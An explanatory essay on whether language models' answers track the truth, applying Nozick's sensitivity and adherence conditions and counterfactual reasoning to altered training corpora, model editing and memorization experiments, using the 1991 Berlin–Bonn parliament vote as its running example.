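# Altered Training Data and Edited Facts as Tests of Whether Language Models Track the Truth

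## What would it mean for a language model's answer to track the truth?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write text from an enormous collection of existing writing, and in the process becomes able to answer many factual questions. For example, the models behind ChatGPT and Claude can correctly answer that Germany's parliament sits in Berlin. Philosophers who study knowledge distinguish an answer that is merely correct from one that depends on the facts, meaning that it would have been different if the facts had been different. They say that a belief that depends on the facts in this way tracks the truth.

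To judge whether a person's belief tracks the truth, we usually have to imagine what they would believe if the facts were different, because nobody can rerun a person's life with one fact changed. Language models are a partial exception. Researchers can change the text that a model learns from, or alter the trained model, and then ask the same question again. How much such an experiment can establish depends on what tracking is and on how a model gets from its training text to an answer.

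### Right by luck

*Knowing what knowing is* (Cambridge University Press, 2018) retells a case of lucky truth that Bertrand Russell described in 1948. Someone sees that a wall clock reads 9:12 and believes that it is 9:12. The belief is true, but the clock stopped at 9:12 the day before. The person wasn't careless, since looking at a clock is how people find out the time. Still, it seems wrong to say that they know what time it is.

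The puzzle is much older than Russell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) quotes a version from the Indian philosopher Dharmottara, who wrote around the year 770. In it, thirsty travellers mistake a mirage for water, but when they reach the spot they happen to find water under a rock. Edmund Gettier made such cases famous in 1963 by using them to argue that knowledge is more than true belief with a good justification.

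One diagnosis is that the belief does not depend on the fact. If it had been 9:20, the passer-by would still have believed it was 9:12. If the ground under the rock had been dry, the mirage would have looked just as wet.

### Nozick's four conditions

The philosopher Robert Nozick turned that diagnosis into a theory of knowledge in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). The abridged chapter in Nozick (1988), *Knowledge and Scepticism*, starts from two familiar requirements for a person S to know a claim p, that p is true and that S believes it. Nozick adds that if p were not true, S would not believe p. Philosophers now call this condition sensitivity, and a belief based on the stopped clock fails it.

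Sensitivity alone lets in some odd cases. Nozick imagines a person floating in a tank while scientists stimulate the person's brain to produce the belief "I am floating in a tank". The belief is true, and it is sensitive because somebody outside the tank would not have it. But the scientists could just as easily have produced the opposite belief. Nozick therefore adds a second condition, adherence: if p were true, S would believe it. This requires S to believe p in slightly different situations where p is true, as well as in the actual one. The person in the tank fails this condition because, if the scientists had chosen the opposite belief, p would still be true but the person would not believe it.

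Adherence also applies to a case Nozick takes from Gilbert Harman. A dictator is killed, and newspapers report it in their first edition, but then every paper in the country falsely denies the story. One person misses all the denials and still believes the truth. If they had seen a later edition, they would have stopped believing it. A language model whose training text happened to include the first edition but not the denials would be in much the same position.

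The last ingredient is the method by which S comes to believe p. A grandmother sees her grandson walking about and believes that he is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her that he was fine. She would then believe he was well even though he was not, which makes her belief look insensitive, although she plainly can tell that he is well by looking at him. Nozick's answer, in a passage that Clarke, Adams and Barker (2017), in *Methods Matter*, quote, is that "the method must be held fixed". What matters is what she would believe if he were ill and she looked at him. With that repair the conditions, which Barrington sets out in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, come to this. S knows p by method M when:

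1. p is true.
2. S believes p by way of M.
3. If p were false and S used M to settle whether p, S would not believe p by way of M (sensitivity).
4. If p were true and S used M to settle whether p, S would believe p by way of M (adherence).

Nozick called condition 3 "variation" and used "sensitivity" for conditions 3 and 4 together, as Becker and Black explain in *The resilience of sensitivity*. The standard use of "sensitivity" is now for condition 3 alone. Fred Dretske and Alvin Goldman had already published versions of the idea in the 1970s. Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement on knowledge, but whether a belief is sensitive doesn't depend on whether knowledge requires it.

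Conditions 3 and 4 are about situations that are not actual, so we need a way to decide which situations count. Philosophers usually do this with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. To test sensitivity, we check whether S believes p in the worlds most like ours in which p is false. To test adherence, we check whether S believes p in nearby worlds in which p is still true but small things differ. Nozick used possible worlds as an aid without committing himself to them. They are convenient because they let us ignore situations very unlike our own. For example, there is presumably a possible world in which the Bundestag secretly meets in Bonn while every journalist in Germany conspires to report from Berlin, but a belief about where the Bundestag meets can be sensitive even if it would be wrong in that world.

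The problem is that "most like ours" is vague. Nozick gives no measure of closeness, as Baumann points out in *Nozick's defense of closure*, and for many claims people could argue at length about which alternative is nearest. It helps to work with a fact that very nearly turned out differently.

### A vote that could have gone the other way

The claim "Germany's parliament sits in Berlin" is such a fact. Parliament here means the Bundestag, the lower house. West Germany had governed itself from Bonn since 1949. The 1990 treaty that united the two German states declared that "the capital of Germany shall be Berlin" (as translated on the Bundestag's English page *The decision to move to Berlin*), but left the seat of parliament and government to be decided later. On 20 June 1991, after debating in Bonn for about twelve hours, the members voted 338 to 320 for Berlin over Bonn.

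Those figures come from a briefing by the parliament's research service (Deutscher Bundestag, 2016), which counts 660 votes cast, including one invalid vote and one abstention. A chart from the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung (2011), *Abstimmung über den Parlaments- und Regierungssitz, 20. Juni 1991*, agrees. *Berlin Reclaims Glory as Capital of Germany* (Los Angeles Times, 1991), published the next morning, gives 337 votes for Berlin, as does a Bundesregierung photo caption, *Bundestag session in 1991/Debate on seat of government/Vote*. The one-vote difference doesn't matter here. On the official count, ten members changing sides would have kept parliament in Bonn, and the research service mentions that a speech by Wolfgang Schäuble, then interior minister, reportedly won over some of the undecided. He could easily have given a worse speech or none at all, and Bonn might then have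 won.

The losing motion also makes it fairly clear what that world would look like. Parliament and government would have stayed in Bonn. The chancellor and ministers would have had second offices in Berlin, and the Bundestag would have travelled there for sessions on especially important political occasions. Berlin would still have been the capital, because the treaty had already made it so. In the actual world, the Bundestag moved in the summer of 1999, though several ministries kept their main seat in Bonn.

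### How a model comes by its answers

A language model has never been to either city. Everything it has on the subject arrives through the following steps.

1. Developers gather a corpus, the whole body of text on which the model will train. It takes in web pages, books, news and computer code, and for large models it runs to trillions of words.
2. They set up a network of weights. These are adjustable numbers, usually billions of them, that start out at random values. The network takes in a stretch of text and puts out a probability for each word that might come next. (Strictly, the units are "tokens", which are often pieces of words.)
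3. They train the network to predict the corpus, adjusting the weights after each batch of text.
4. They fine-tune the result, which means that they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of text. Commercial developers use example conversations, among other things, to turn a predictor of web pages into an assistant that answers questions.
5. A user types a prompt. The model computes probabilities for the next word, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

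Step 3 does most of the work. Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "In 1999 the Bundestag moved from Bonn to Berlin". The network reads as far as "to" and gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.2. The training program measures the error as the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 1.6. It then calculates, for every weight, which direction of change would make the error smaller, and nudges each weight slightly that way. If the network later gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.9 in the same place, the error is down to about 0.1. Training repeats this across the corpus, and the goal throughout is a low total:

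error = −Σ log P(next word | the words before it)

That formula has no term for truth. The program compares the model's prediction with the next word in the text, whether or not the text is accurate. If the training text places the Bundestag in Bonn, a model gets a low error by predicting "Bonn", even though the Bundestag now sits in Berlin. People who write or grade example answers for fine-tuning may correct such mistakes, but their corrections are also human testimony, and the model still has no independent way to check where the Bundestag sits.

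A model's weights stay fixed once training stops. What the model learned about the Bundestag is spread across numbers that it also uses for French grammar and cake recipes, so nobody can open the file and find a line that reads "Bundestag: Berlin". This is one reason it is hard to identify the basis of an answer by inspecting the weights.

Many chatbots can also search the web before they answer. Searching is a different method in Nozick's sense, closer to the grandmother looking than to her remembering. The question about altered training concerns answers that come from the weights alone.

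### Belief, in a modest sense

Nozick's conditions are about beliefs, and it is controversial whether a language model has any. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives what it calls the easiest argument that they do. Models can say what the capital of France is, so people naturally take them to know it, and knowing something requires believing it. This argument helps little here, because the question is whether models know things.

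The same paper's distinction between belief and imagining is more useful. Both represent the world as being a certain way, but only belief is mistaken if the world is not that way. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake if they aren't one. Similarly, a model writing a spy novel set in 1985 should put the Bundestag in Bonn. This doesn't show that the model is wrong about where the parliament sits today, so a single output is poor evidence of what it believes.

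In this report, a model believes a claim if it has a stable disposition to answer and reason as if the claim were true. This leaves open whether the model believes anything in the full human sense. The disposition has to persist when the question's wording changes and appear in the model's answers to related questions. For example, a model that believes the Bundestag sits in Berlin should send a visitor who wants to watch a debate to Berlin, and should name the Spree, not the Rhine, as the river outside.

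A model may also believe neither a claim nor its denial. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) defines this state with thresholds. A statement counts as true for a model if its probability, given what the model acquired in training, reaches some threshold, and as false if the probability of its negation reaches a separate threshold. If neither does, the statement is neither true nor false for that model. This matters when interpreting experiments because sensitivity only requires that a model not believe a claim in a world where it is false. In the world where Bonn won the vote, a sensitive model must stop believing "Berlin", but it need not answer "Bonn". A model that is undecided about Bonn in that world can meet this requirement, but it falls short in another way because it has missed a truth it could have learned.

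### From the fact to the answer

Nozick thought of knowledge as something that usually reaches its object through "intermediate links", and the sceptic's worry as the possibility that the links might be in place with no fact at the far end. For a language model the links are unusually easy to list:

fact → writers → corpus → weights → answer

The Bundestag sits in Berlin, and reporters, officials and encyclopedia editors write that it does. Developers collect some of this text and train a model on it, and the resulting weights, given a prompt, produce the answer "Berlin". This chain can fail at any step. The writers might be repeating each other, the developers might have collected text from the wrong decade, or the model might have learned something other than what the sentences state.

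Whether a model's answer would have been different if the facts were different depends on which method we hold fixed. Suppose the method is "consulting these particular weights". Then in the world where Bonn is the capital, the model still has weights that produce "Berlin", so its belief is insensitive. Every other belief it has about the world is insensitive too, because this description of the method holds the evidence fixed. Barrington finds the same problem with the grandmother: if her method is "watching Grandson zipping around", he will be zipping around even in the world where he is ill, so she can never tell the difference. A more sensible description for a model is something like "training by this recipe on what people have written, then answering from the weights", which keeps the procedure constant and lets the text vary with the facts. Barrington complains that Nozick offers no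 principled way to choose between such descriptions, and that is fair. But holding the weights fixed removes the only way the facts could affect the model's answer, so it is a strange way to test whether they do.

With the method settled, sensitivity breaks into two claims. Call the text that people would have written, had p been false, the counterfactual corpus.

- If p were false, the developers would have collected the counterfactual corpus instead of the actual one.
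- A model that trained on the counterfactual corpus by the same recipe would not believe p.

We have to judge the claim about what developers would have collected by history and common sense. In the Bundestag's case it is almost certainly true, since newspaper coverage would have been different if parliament had stayed where it was. Experiments can test only the claim about training. Researchers intervene at different points along the chain, and how directly their results bear on sensitivity depends on the point they choose.

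| Where researchers intervene | What they do | What they leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus | Train a model from the start on text with some documents missing, on old text, or on text that contradicts itself | The training recipe |
| A later portion of the training text | Fine-tune a finished model on documents that treat a false claim as true | The original corpus, which the model has already learned from |
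| The weights | Change the numbers directly so that the model gives a new answer about one fact | The corpus, and the model's other answers if all goes well |

Changing the corpus comes closest to what condition 3 describes, because the model arrives at its answer by the usual method and only the evidence differs. It also takes the most compute, since each altered corpus needs its own training run. Fine-tuning takes far less, but it creates a situation that condition 3 does not cover. The model is first trained on text from a world where the Bundestag sits in Berlin and then on text saying that it sits in Bonn, whereas in a world where it sat in Bonn, the training text would not have reported a move to Berlin. Weight editing bypasses text and changes the model directly, roughly as the operators did to the person in Nozick's tank. An edit can therefore provide evidence about the last arrow,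 from weights to answer, but no direct evidence about the earlier arrows.

An experimenter can also change too much. Adding suppositions to a counterfactual can change whether it is true, as Mayo-Wilson (2026) illustrates with American football in *Phil. 450 Lecture 4*. It may well be true that the Seattle Seahawks, who lost Super Bowl 49, would have won if they had called a running play at the end. But the claim becomes false if we also suppose that their opponents then returned the kick-off for a touchdown. Similarly, if a researcher deletes every document that mentions Berlin and the model stops saying "Berlin", the researcher has learned very little about the Bonn world, where people would still have written about Berlin constantly. The quality of the test depends on how closely the altered text matches the counterfactual corpus, and working out what belongs in that corpus takes some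 care.

### The model that says "Berlin" regardless

A crude model could answer any question about a German institution by naming the city that appears most often near the word "Germany". Asked where Germany's parliament sits, it would correctly answer "Berlin". But it would be relying on a surface regularity, a pattern in the text that a model can use without representing the fact that the text states.

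If the crude model is given the text of the Bonn world, where Bonn is the capital, it still outputs "Berlin", and this time it is wrong. Berlin is still by far the largest city there, and people write about the Wall and the chancellor's second office in the city, so "Berlin" and "Germany" still appear together in millions of documents. The model's answer in the actual world was true in the way that the stopped clock was right at 9:12. No number of correct answers about the actual world would have exposed this, because there the regularity and the fact give the same answer.

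A better model would have to process what sentences mean. Newspapers in the Bonn world would occasionally print a sentence such as "The Bundestag, which sits in Bonn, met in Berlin on Tuesday to mark the anniversary". Because both cities appear and "Berlin" directly follows "met in", a model would need the grammar to work out that the Bundestag's seat is Bonn.

However, a model can satisfy condition 3 by following a shallow cue, if the cue changes when the fact does. Suppose that a slightly less crude model answers with the city that appears most often near the word "Bundestag". If the vote had gone to Bonn, twenty-odd years of parliamentary reporting would carry a Bonn dateline, and the model would probably answer "Bonn" without having understood any sentence about where the Bundestag sits. Its belief that the Bundestag sits in Berlin would therefore count as sensitive under condition 3.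 So a changed answer on altered text does not yet show whether the model followed the statements in the text or only which words appear near each other.

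## Which training text belongs to the world in which a fact is false?

To find out whether a model would still believe that the Bundestag sits in Berlin if the Bundestag sat in Bonn, a researcher would ideally train a model on text from a world where it does sit in Bonn. Nobody has that text, so the researcher has to work out what people would have written, and for some facts that question has no definite answer.

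### The Bonn world's library

Much of the counterfactual corpus already exists, because text written before the vote of 20 June 1991 needs no changes. This includes decades of speeches in favour of Berlin. According to a Bundestag history page, members often affirmed their commitment to Berlin as the "former and future capital" during the Cold War. A researcher who deleted those speeches because they seem wrong for a world where the Bundestag chose Bonn would be removing text that both worlds share.

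Text from the 1990s is partly the same in both worlds. The Bundestag kept meeting in Bonn for most of the decade because, as German History in Documents and Images explains, Berlin first had to build a new government district. So a 1995 report of a pensions debate in Bonn could appear in either world, and the main difference in those years is the coverage of the planned move. After 1999 the texts differ more and more, and no one can work out all the differences.

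| Text | In the world where Bonn won |
|---|---|
| The 1990 treaty clause that names Berlin as capital | The same |
| A newspaper report of the vote, 21 June 1991 | Gives the opposite result |
| A 1995 report of a pensions debate in Bonn | The same, or nearly |
| A 2010 report of a pensions debate in Berlin | Has a Bonn dateline, if the debate happens at all |
| A guidebook's pages on the Reichstag, the building where the Bundestag now meets | Different, but nobody can say how the building would have ended up |
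| A Berlin baker's website | Much the same, perhaps with fewer ministries among the customers |
| Biographies of chancellors who took office after 1999 | Undetermined, since different people might have won |

The word "capital" is easy to edit wrongly here, because Berlin is the capital in both worlds. On its history page, the Bundestag conflates the treaty with the vote and credits the 1991 vote with making Berlin the capital again. A researcher who relied on that page might change "Berlin is the capital of Germany" to "Bonn is the capital of Germany" in millions of documents, and would then be testing a different supposition.

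### Keeping the past fixed

One could object that the old speeches should change too, because if Bonn had won, the members must have cared less about Berlin, and their earlier speeches would have been cooler. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, calls this reasoning back-tracking. In one of his examples, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask so soon after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis thinks that people can go along with this argument while someone is making it, but soon return to treating the past as settled. On the usual reading, Jim asks despite the quarrel and Jack refuses.

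On that reading, we keep the past exactly as it was until shortly before the event, make the smallest change that brings the event about, and let everything follow from there by the ordinary laws of nature. In the Bonn example, the change could be a less persuasive speech from Schäuble.

The world that results need not look much like ours, and this led the philosopher Kit Fine to object. It seems true that if Richard Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and the signal fizzles out in the wire looks far more like ours than a world in ruins does. If we have to consult the most similar world, it seems that there would have been no war. Lewis replies that the relevant kind of similarity follows an order of priority:

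1. Avoid large, widespread and varied breaches of the laws of nature.
2. Make the region of space and time in which the two worlds match exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local breaches.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate resemblance.

Making the signal fizzle requires an extra small breach and achieves only an approximate match, since Nixon's fingerprints are still on the button and the click is still on tape. An exact match would require a very large breach, because the fingerprints, the tape, Nixon's memories and the light that had already left through the window would each need a different correction.

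Both of these worlds have counterparts among training corpora. The easiest alteration is to replace "Berlin" with "Bonn" only in sentences about parliament. The result closely resembles the actual corpus, but that kind of resemblance counts for almost nothing on Lewis's ordering, and the remaining articles about the new government district beside the Spree would make little sense. In the world at the other extreme, parliament sits in Bonn but everybody writes that it sits in Berlin. That would take something like Nixon's cover-up, with thousands of reporters, taxi drivers and hotel managers all making the same mistake. The need for so many matching errors is the best reason to think that text about a well-recorded event would have been different if the event had been different.

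Elga argues in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence* that Lewis's priorities fail to keep the past fixed in many ordinary cases. A researcher building a corpus can avoid the dispute by stipulating that the past stays fixed. Lewis thinks this approach works well enough for ordinary suppositions with a definite date.

How much of the training text changes depends on when the fact became different. Suppose the Bundestag does not sit in Berlin today, and we don't say since when. Lewis's priorities favour a long exact match with actual history, and therefore a late change, such as a burst pipe last week that sent the members back to Bonn. In that world nearly all the text ever written about the Bundestag is the same as ours, and a model that learnt from it would answer "Berlin". Almost every belief a model has about the present would then be insensitive, as would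 much of what people believe from reading. If the 1991 vote had gone the other way instead, more than thirty years of text would be different. Anyone designing an experiment with altered text therefore has to decide when the fact changed, and the result applies only to that way of making the fact false.

### Many possible worlds

The Bonn example is unusually simple because the losing motion described the alternative. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) discusses cases where nothing does. The paper is about changing a trained model's answer about one fact, but the "problem of many possible worlds" it describes applies equally to training text. Suppose you learn that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They might both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Or suppose you learn that the British prime minister no longer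 lives at 10 Downing Street. The prime minister could live in many other places, and there is little reason to prefer one. Hase and colleagues think that many claims of the form "it is not the case that X" leave the alternatives open in this way.

To make it false that the prime minister lives at 10 Downing Street, a researcher therefore has to invent another address and a corpus to go with it. The choice of address matters fairly little for sensitivity, which requires only that the model stop believing in 10 Downing Street. A thousand articles about any other house should be enough. The choice of possible world matters more when the worlds differ in how much people would write about the change. If the prime minister had moved openly to a bigger house, every newspaper would mention it, but if the move had been kept secret for security reasons and the prime minister still posed for photographs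 at the old front door, the newspapers would read as they do now. A model might pass the test in the first world, but it would fail in the second.

### Counting all the worlds

One way out is to stop searching for the nearest world and to weigh all of them by their probability. Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, does this by replacing Nozick's two counterfactual conditions with conditional probabilities:

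P(S does not believe p | p is false) > s (sensitivity)

P(S believes p | p is true) > t (adherence)

The thresholds s and t depend on how much the person judging S minds each kind of mistake. *Tracking the Evidence* states both of Roush's conditions with a threshold of 0.95, which is adequate for the examples below.

Roush argues against relying on similarity with an example in which you are looking at a tree and know that it is there. In one possible world, a tiny cosmic ray has just vaporised the tree and sits in its place, looking to you exactly like a tree. In another, landscapers have cut the tree down and trucked it away. The cosmic-ray world is physically much more similar to ours than the landscapers' world, and you would be fooled in it. Yet nobody thinks that this stops you from knowing that there is a tree, because the cosmic ray is too improbable to matter. On Roush's account,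 such a world still counts, but only in proportion to its probability. We can treat the secret move from Downing Street the same way.

Conditional probabilities reintroduce back-tracking. If you learnt that Bonn had won the vote, you might reasonably guess that the newspapers of May 1991 had been more favourable to Bonn than they actually were. Roush therefore adds rules about what to hold fixed. Roughly, something may vary if the falsity of p affects it more than it affects whether p is false. Articles published before the vote could have swayed the members, but the vote could not have changed those articles, so they stay fixed. Articles published after the vote may vary.

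For a language model the probability of a false answer splits into two parts. A model that answers from its weights has no contact with the Bundestag except through its corpus, C. Once we know which corpus it learnt from, knowing where the Bundestag really sits doesn't help us predict its answer any better. So

P(answers p | p false) = Σ P(C | p false) × P(answers p | C)

where the sum runs over all the corpora that developers might have collected. P(C | p false) is the probability of ending up with a particular corpus if p is false. P(answers p | C) is the probability that a model gives p as its answer after training on that corpus, averaged over the random starting weights and over different ways of asking. (Answers are standing in for beliefs here, so we would still need to check that the model gives the same answer in related questions.)

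Take some invented figures. If Bonn had won, the text would have reflected this with probability 0.95. A model that trained on such text would still answer "Berlin" 10% of the time, perhaps because the city appears so often in German news. If the text did not reflect the change, the model would answer "Berlin" 98% of the time. Then

P(answers "Berlin" | Bonn won) = (0.95 × 0.10) + (0.05 × 0.98) = 0.095 + 0.049 = 0.144

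So the model avoids the false answer with probability 0.856, below the threshold of 0.95. About a third of the failures occur because the text did not change, and better training on the same text would not prevent those. Even a model that never answered "Berlin" after training on Bonn text would barely pass, with a probability of 0.951. If the text had only an even chance of reflecting the change, the original model would give the false answer 54% of the time, even though the model and its training would be no worse.

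An experiment with altered text measures P(answers p | C) but not P(C | p false), because the researcher chose the text. In the example, a researcher could measure the 10% by experiment, but the 0.95 would have to come from what we know about journalists, archives and web scraping.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, draw a similar chain from facts to answers as a graph. They revised the graph until they agreed on it, and it encodes their assumptions about what causes what, including the arrow from facts to sentences. They call retraining on altered data the classic way to measure the data's effect on a model, but highly impractical with large models, so they estimate the effect from existing data.

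### Facts that text follows, and facts it doesn't

How safe it is to assume that text would have changed depends on the fact. The location of a parliament is among the safest cases, because many people write about it for unrelated reasons and most of them would notice if it were in another city. Single documents can still be wrong, like the Bundesregierung photo caption that is off by one vote, but a corpus contains so many reports of where the Bundestag sits that one bad caption hardly matters. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, predicts that models with access only to text should do well where the text is dense, stable and repetitive, and should struggle with obscure sources, recent events and fine measurements.

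Obscure facts are riskier because so little text depends on them. For example, the height of a village church tower might appear on only one local-history page. If the tower were two metres taller, the number on that page would probably be different, and the rest of the corpus would be the same. If the developers never collected the page, the corpus would be the same for either height, so the model's answer could not depend on the tower's height. The model may still offer a height, since it has read about many church towers, and it may happen to be right. Reynolds has a similar example in which a model writes that a sample contains 3.2 milligrams of lead because numbers like that suit the genre.

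There is plenty of text about popular misconceptions, but most of it would read the same whether or not the claims were true. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) notes that a statement can be frequent in a corpus and still be false. For example, the story that goldfish forget everything after three seconds is funny, so people would repeat it whether or not it were true. If it were true, only the few people who test the memory of fish would have to write something different. A model that had learned the story from jokes would then be right only by luck, since it would repeat the story either way.

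Reynolds points out that propaganda can also leave traces in a corpus that last as long as those of careful measurement, even though its writers wrote to satisfy an audience or a party. On Reynolds's account, training text gives a model a connection to the facts only if people corrected that text, or its sources, against the facts, and the effects of their corrections survive training.

The idea of a counterfactual corpus runs into trouble when the altered fact is a law of nature. Lewis's recipe covers only suppositions about a particular time, and he gives "If gravity went by the inverse cube of distance" as one it cannot handle. If gravity had always worked that way, planets could not have kept stable orbits, and presumably there would be nobody to write physics textbooks. A researcher can easily produce textbooks that contain an inverse-cube law, but they belong to a world in which physicists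 have got gravity wrong. Hase and colleagues run into the same difficulty with a moon made of cheese. They wonder whether the Apollo missions would have brought back cheese and the public would have been told that it was rock.

Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so there is no world in which 17 × 24 is something other than 408. P(C | p false) is therefore undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by a probability of zero. Roush accepts that switching to probabilities does not solve this problem and proposes a different test. Someone who knows that q implies p should be likely to believe p if they believe q, and unlikely to keep believing q if they give up p. A comparable test for a model might check whether its answers to 17 × 24 and 408 ÷ 24 are consistent.

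Researchers can still train a model on wrong sums to see which answer it gives when its sources disagree. Real corpora already contain contradictory answers to the same question, as *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes. But the experiment cannot test whether the model's belief is sensitive, because there is no world in which the wrong sum is right.

### One corpus, two worlds

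Suppose a researcher somehow produces a complete and convincing Bonn corpus. It would fit both a world in which Bonn won the vote and people reported it honestly and a world in which Berlin won and everyone has lied about it since. A model that learns only from the text will give the same answers in either world, but its answer "Bonn" will be right in the first and wrong in the second. Readers of Harman's newspapers, which all denied that the dictator was dead, are in a small version of the second world.

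The model's 10% rate of answering "Berlin" is therefore good for sensitivity in the honest Bonn world, where that answer is wrong, but bad for adherence in the lying world, where it is right. The effect on adherence may be small, because lies on that scale are rare. Suppose that, when Berlin wins, the text reports this with probability 0.99 and otherwise places parliament in Bonn. Then the model gives the right answer with probability (0.99 × 0.98) + (0.01 × 0.10), or about 0.97, which is above the threshold.

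The same figures give a rough measure of how strongly the text supports a claim. A Bonn corpus has a probability of 0.95 if Bonn won and 0.01 if Berlin won, so finding one is strong evidence that Bonn won, with a likelihood ratio of 95 to 1. For the goldfish story the ratio would be close to 1 to 1, so how often people tell it is almost no evidence of whether it is true.

A researcher who trains a model on false articles about a parliament in Bonn has changed only the text, since the Bundestag is still in Berlin. To count the result as evidence about sensitivity, we have to treat the corpus as a stand-in for what people would have written if the Bundestag really were in Bonn. That is reasonable if the alteration is thorough. But if the researcher adds a thousand articles about the Bundestag in Bonn and leaves in all the restaurant reviews that mention members of parliament walking over from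 the Reichstag, an attentive reader would suspect the articles. If the model keeps answering "Berlin", it may be insensitive, or it may have rightly given more weight to the reviews than to the false articles. The less thorough the alteration, the harder it is to tell which has happened.

### What the method includes

All of these calculations treat the training procedure as the method that we hold fixed. Other choices are possible, and they change the verdict.

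*On Relativizing the Sensitivity Condition to Belief-Formation Methods* (2024) describes the general difficulty of specifying a method. If the description is too fine, every belief the method produces is trivially insensitive, and if it is too coarse, the old counterexamples return. For a language model, "answering from these exact weights" is too fine, while "asking a language model" is too coarse because it covers both a model that learnt from encyclopedias and one that learnt from jokes. The training procedure, which includes the kinds of source that developers collect, the filters they apply and the way they train the model, lies somewhere between the two.

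Black and Murphy (2007) give a reason to prefer it in *In Defense of Sensitivity*. On their reading, the spirit of the sensitivity condition is that a person's method should respond to the environment by distinguishing situations in which p is true from relevant situations in which p is false. The environment affects a training procedure through what people write, but it no longer affects the weights once training is finished.

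*On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives* (Zhao, 2025) compares two places to put the method in the sensitivity condition. One version puts it in the "if" clause, as in "if p were false and S used M, S would not believe p." The other puts it in the main clause, as in "if p were false, S would not believe p by way of M." Both give the right result for Nozick's grandmother, who can see that her grandson is well. But suppose her eyesight is too poor to tell a sick person from a healthy one, and her family would still keep him away if he were ill. The main-clause version counts her belief as sensitive, because if he were ill she would rely on her family's word and would not believe anything about his health by looking. This result is wrong, since she can't see well enough to tell whether he is ill.

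The crude model that names whichever city appears most often near "Germany" can go wrong in the same way. Suppose in the Bonn world users would have complained about its answers, and the developers would have added a web search. The model would then not be answering from its weights in that world, so its actual belief in "Berlin" passes the main-clause version. The "if"-clause version keeps the model answering from its weights, so the belief fails, as it should. Researchers who retrain a model by the same recipe on different text are using the "if"-clause version.

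Zhao objects that this version is too strict about induction. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down a chute that has never failed, and a moment later believes that the bag is in the basement. If it were not there, it would have snagged in the chute, and Ernie would still believe that it had arrived. His belief is insensitive, yet he seems to know where his rubbish is. A model's beliefs about the present are insensitive in the same way. Its training text stops at some date, and if a burst pipe forces the Bundestag to leave Berlin the following week, the model will still answer "Berlin". Anyone who thinks that Ernie knows should hesitate to count this insensitivity against the model.

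The method can also include the prompt. Reynolds assesses an "arrangement", meaning a model together with whatever prompt, records, tools and human reviewers are available for the task. Changes in the world after training ends don't affect the weights, but they can affect the prompt. If a user pastes in a newspaper report about the burst pipe, the arrangement can produce the right answer even though the weights alone would not. The correction usually lasts only for that conversation. A prompt can also lead the model to a wrong answer. Someone who asks which street in Bonn the Bundestag is on might well get the name of a street in Bonn. The arrangement would then fail adherence, even if the model answers a neutral question correctly every time.

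For experiments on altered text, the sensible choice is the training procedure, which includes fine-tuning as well as the original corpus. In the Bonn world, the people who write example answers for a chatbot would know that parliament sits in Bonn and write their examples accordingly. A researcher who rewrites the web pages but reuses the existing example conversations has left some of the Berlin world's text in the training data.

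## What does a model say when the relevant text is missing from its training data?

The easiest way to alter a training corpus is to leave part of it out, because researchers don't have to invent replacement text or guess what newspapers would have printed if events had gone differently. Some researchers remove single documents from a collection of millions, and others remove everything written after a certain year.

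### One document at a time

A model that can complete a sentence about a village church may have learnt it from one web page, or it may have read so much about churches that it would have managed anyway. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, separate the two by comparing models that trained on the page with models that didn't. They adapted a formula that Vitaly Feldman had proposed for models that sort items into classes. The counterfactual memorization of a document x is

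mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x), where x is in S] − E[M(A(S), x), where x is not in S]

S is a random subset of the corpus and A is the training procedure, so A(S) is the model trained on S. M measures how well that model does on x. Zhang and colleagues use the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. E is the average over many random subsets and over the randomness of training.

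To estimate this, they train many models, each on its own random subset. For any document, some of the models will have trained on it (the IN models) and the rest won't have (the OUT models):

mem(x) ≈ mean accuracy of the IN models on x − mean accuracy of the OUT models on x

In an example with invented figures, three models trained on a local-history page that gives the height of a church tower predict 62%, 54% and 64% of its tokens correctly, an average of 60%. Three models that didn't train on the page predict 30%, 35% and 31% correctly, an average of 32%. The page's score is the difference, 0.60 − 0.32 = 0.28. The models that didn't train on the page still get about a third of the tokens right because much of any page is grammar and stock phrases, and the subtraction removes that part from the score.

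Researchers can use one set of models, each trained on a random subset of the corpus, to estimate the effect of every document. Training two models that differ in a single document would require a new pair for each document, and chance differences between two training runs are large enough to hide the effect of one document.

Zhang and colleagues measured memorization of news articles, general web pages and English Wikipedia. From each collection, they took the first 2^21 documents (about 2.1 million) and trained 400 models on random quarters of them, so each document was in the training text of roughly 100 models and missing from the rest. The models were small, with about 112 million weights each, and went through their text 60 times, which is more than usual. On news, they correctly predicted 47.6% of tokens in articles they had trained on and 31.1% in articles they hadn't. The average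 memorization score should therefore be roughly 16.5 points, the difference between the two.

Their printed examples have scores from 0.65 down to 0.036. An old press notice written entirely in capital letters scores highest. A report about a Texas school that withdrew a pupil's suspension scores 0.28. Two articles about stock options score lowest. They differ in little more than the company and the prices, so a model trained without one of them has probably read something almost identical. About 38,000 of the news articles had at least one near-duplicate, and among these the correlation between an article's score and its number of near-duplicates was −0.39. Very garbled documents also score low, because even the IN models can't learn them.

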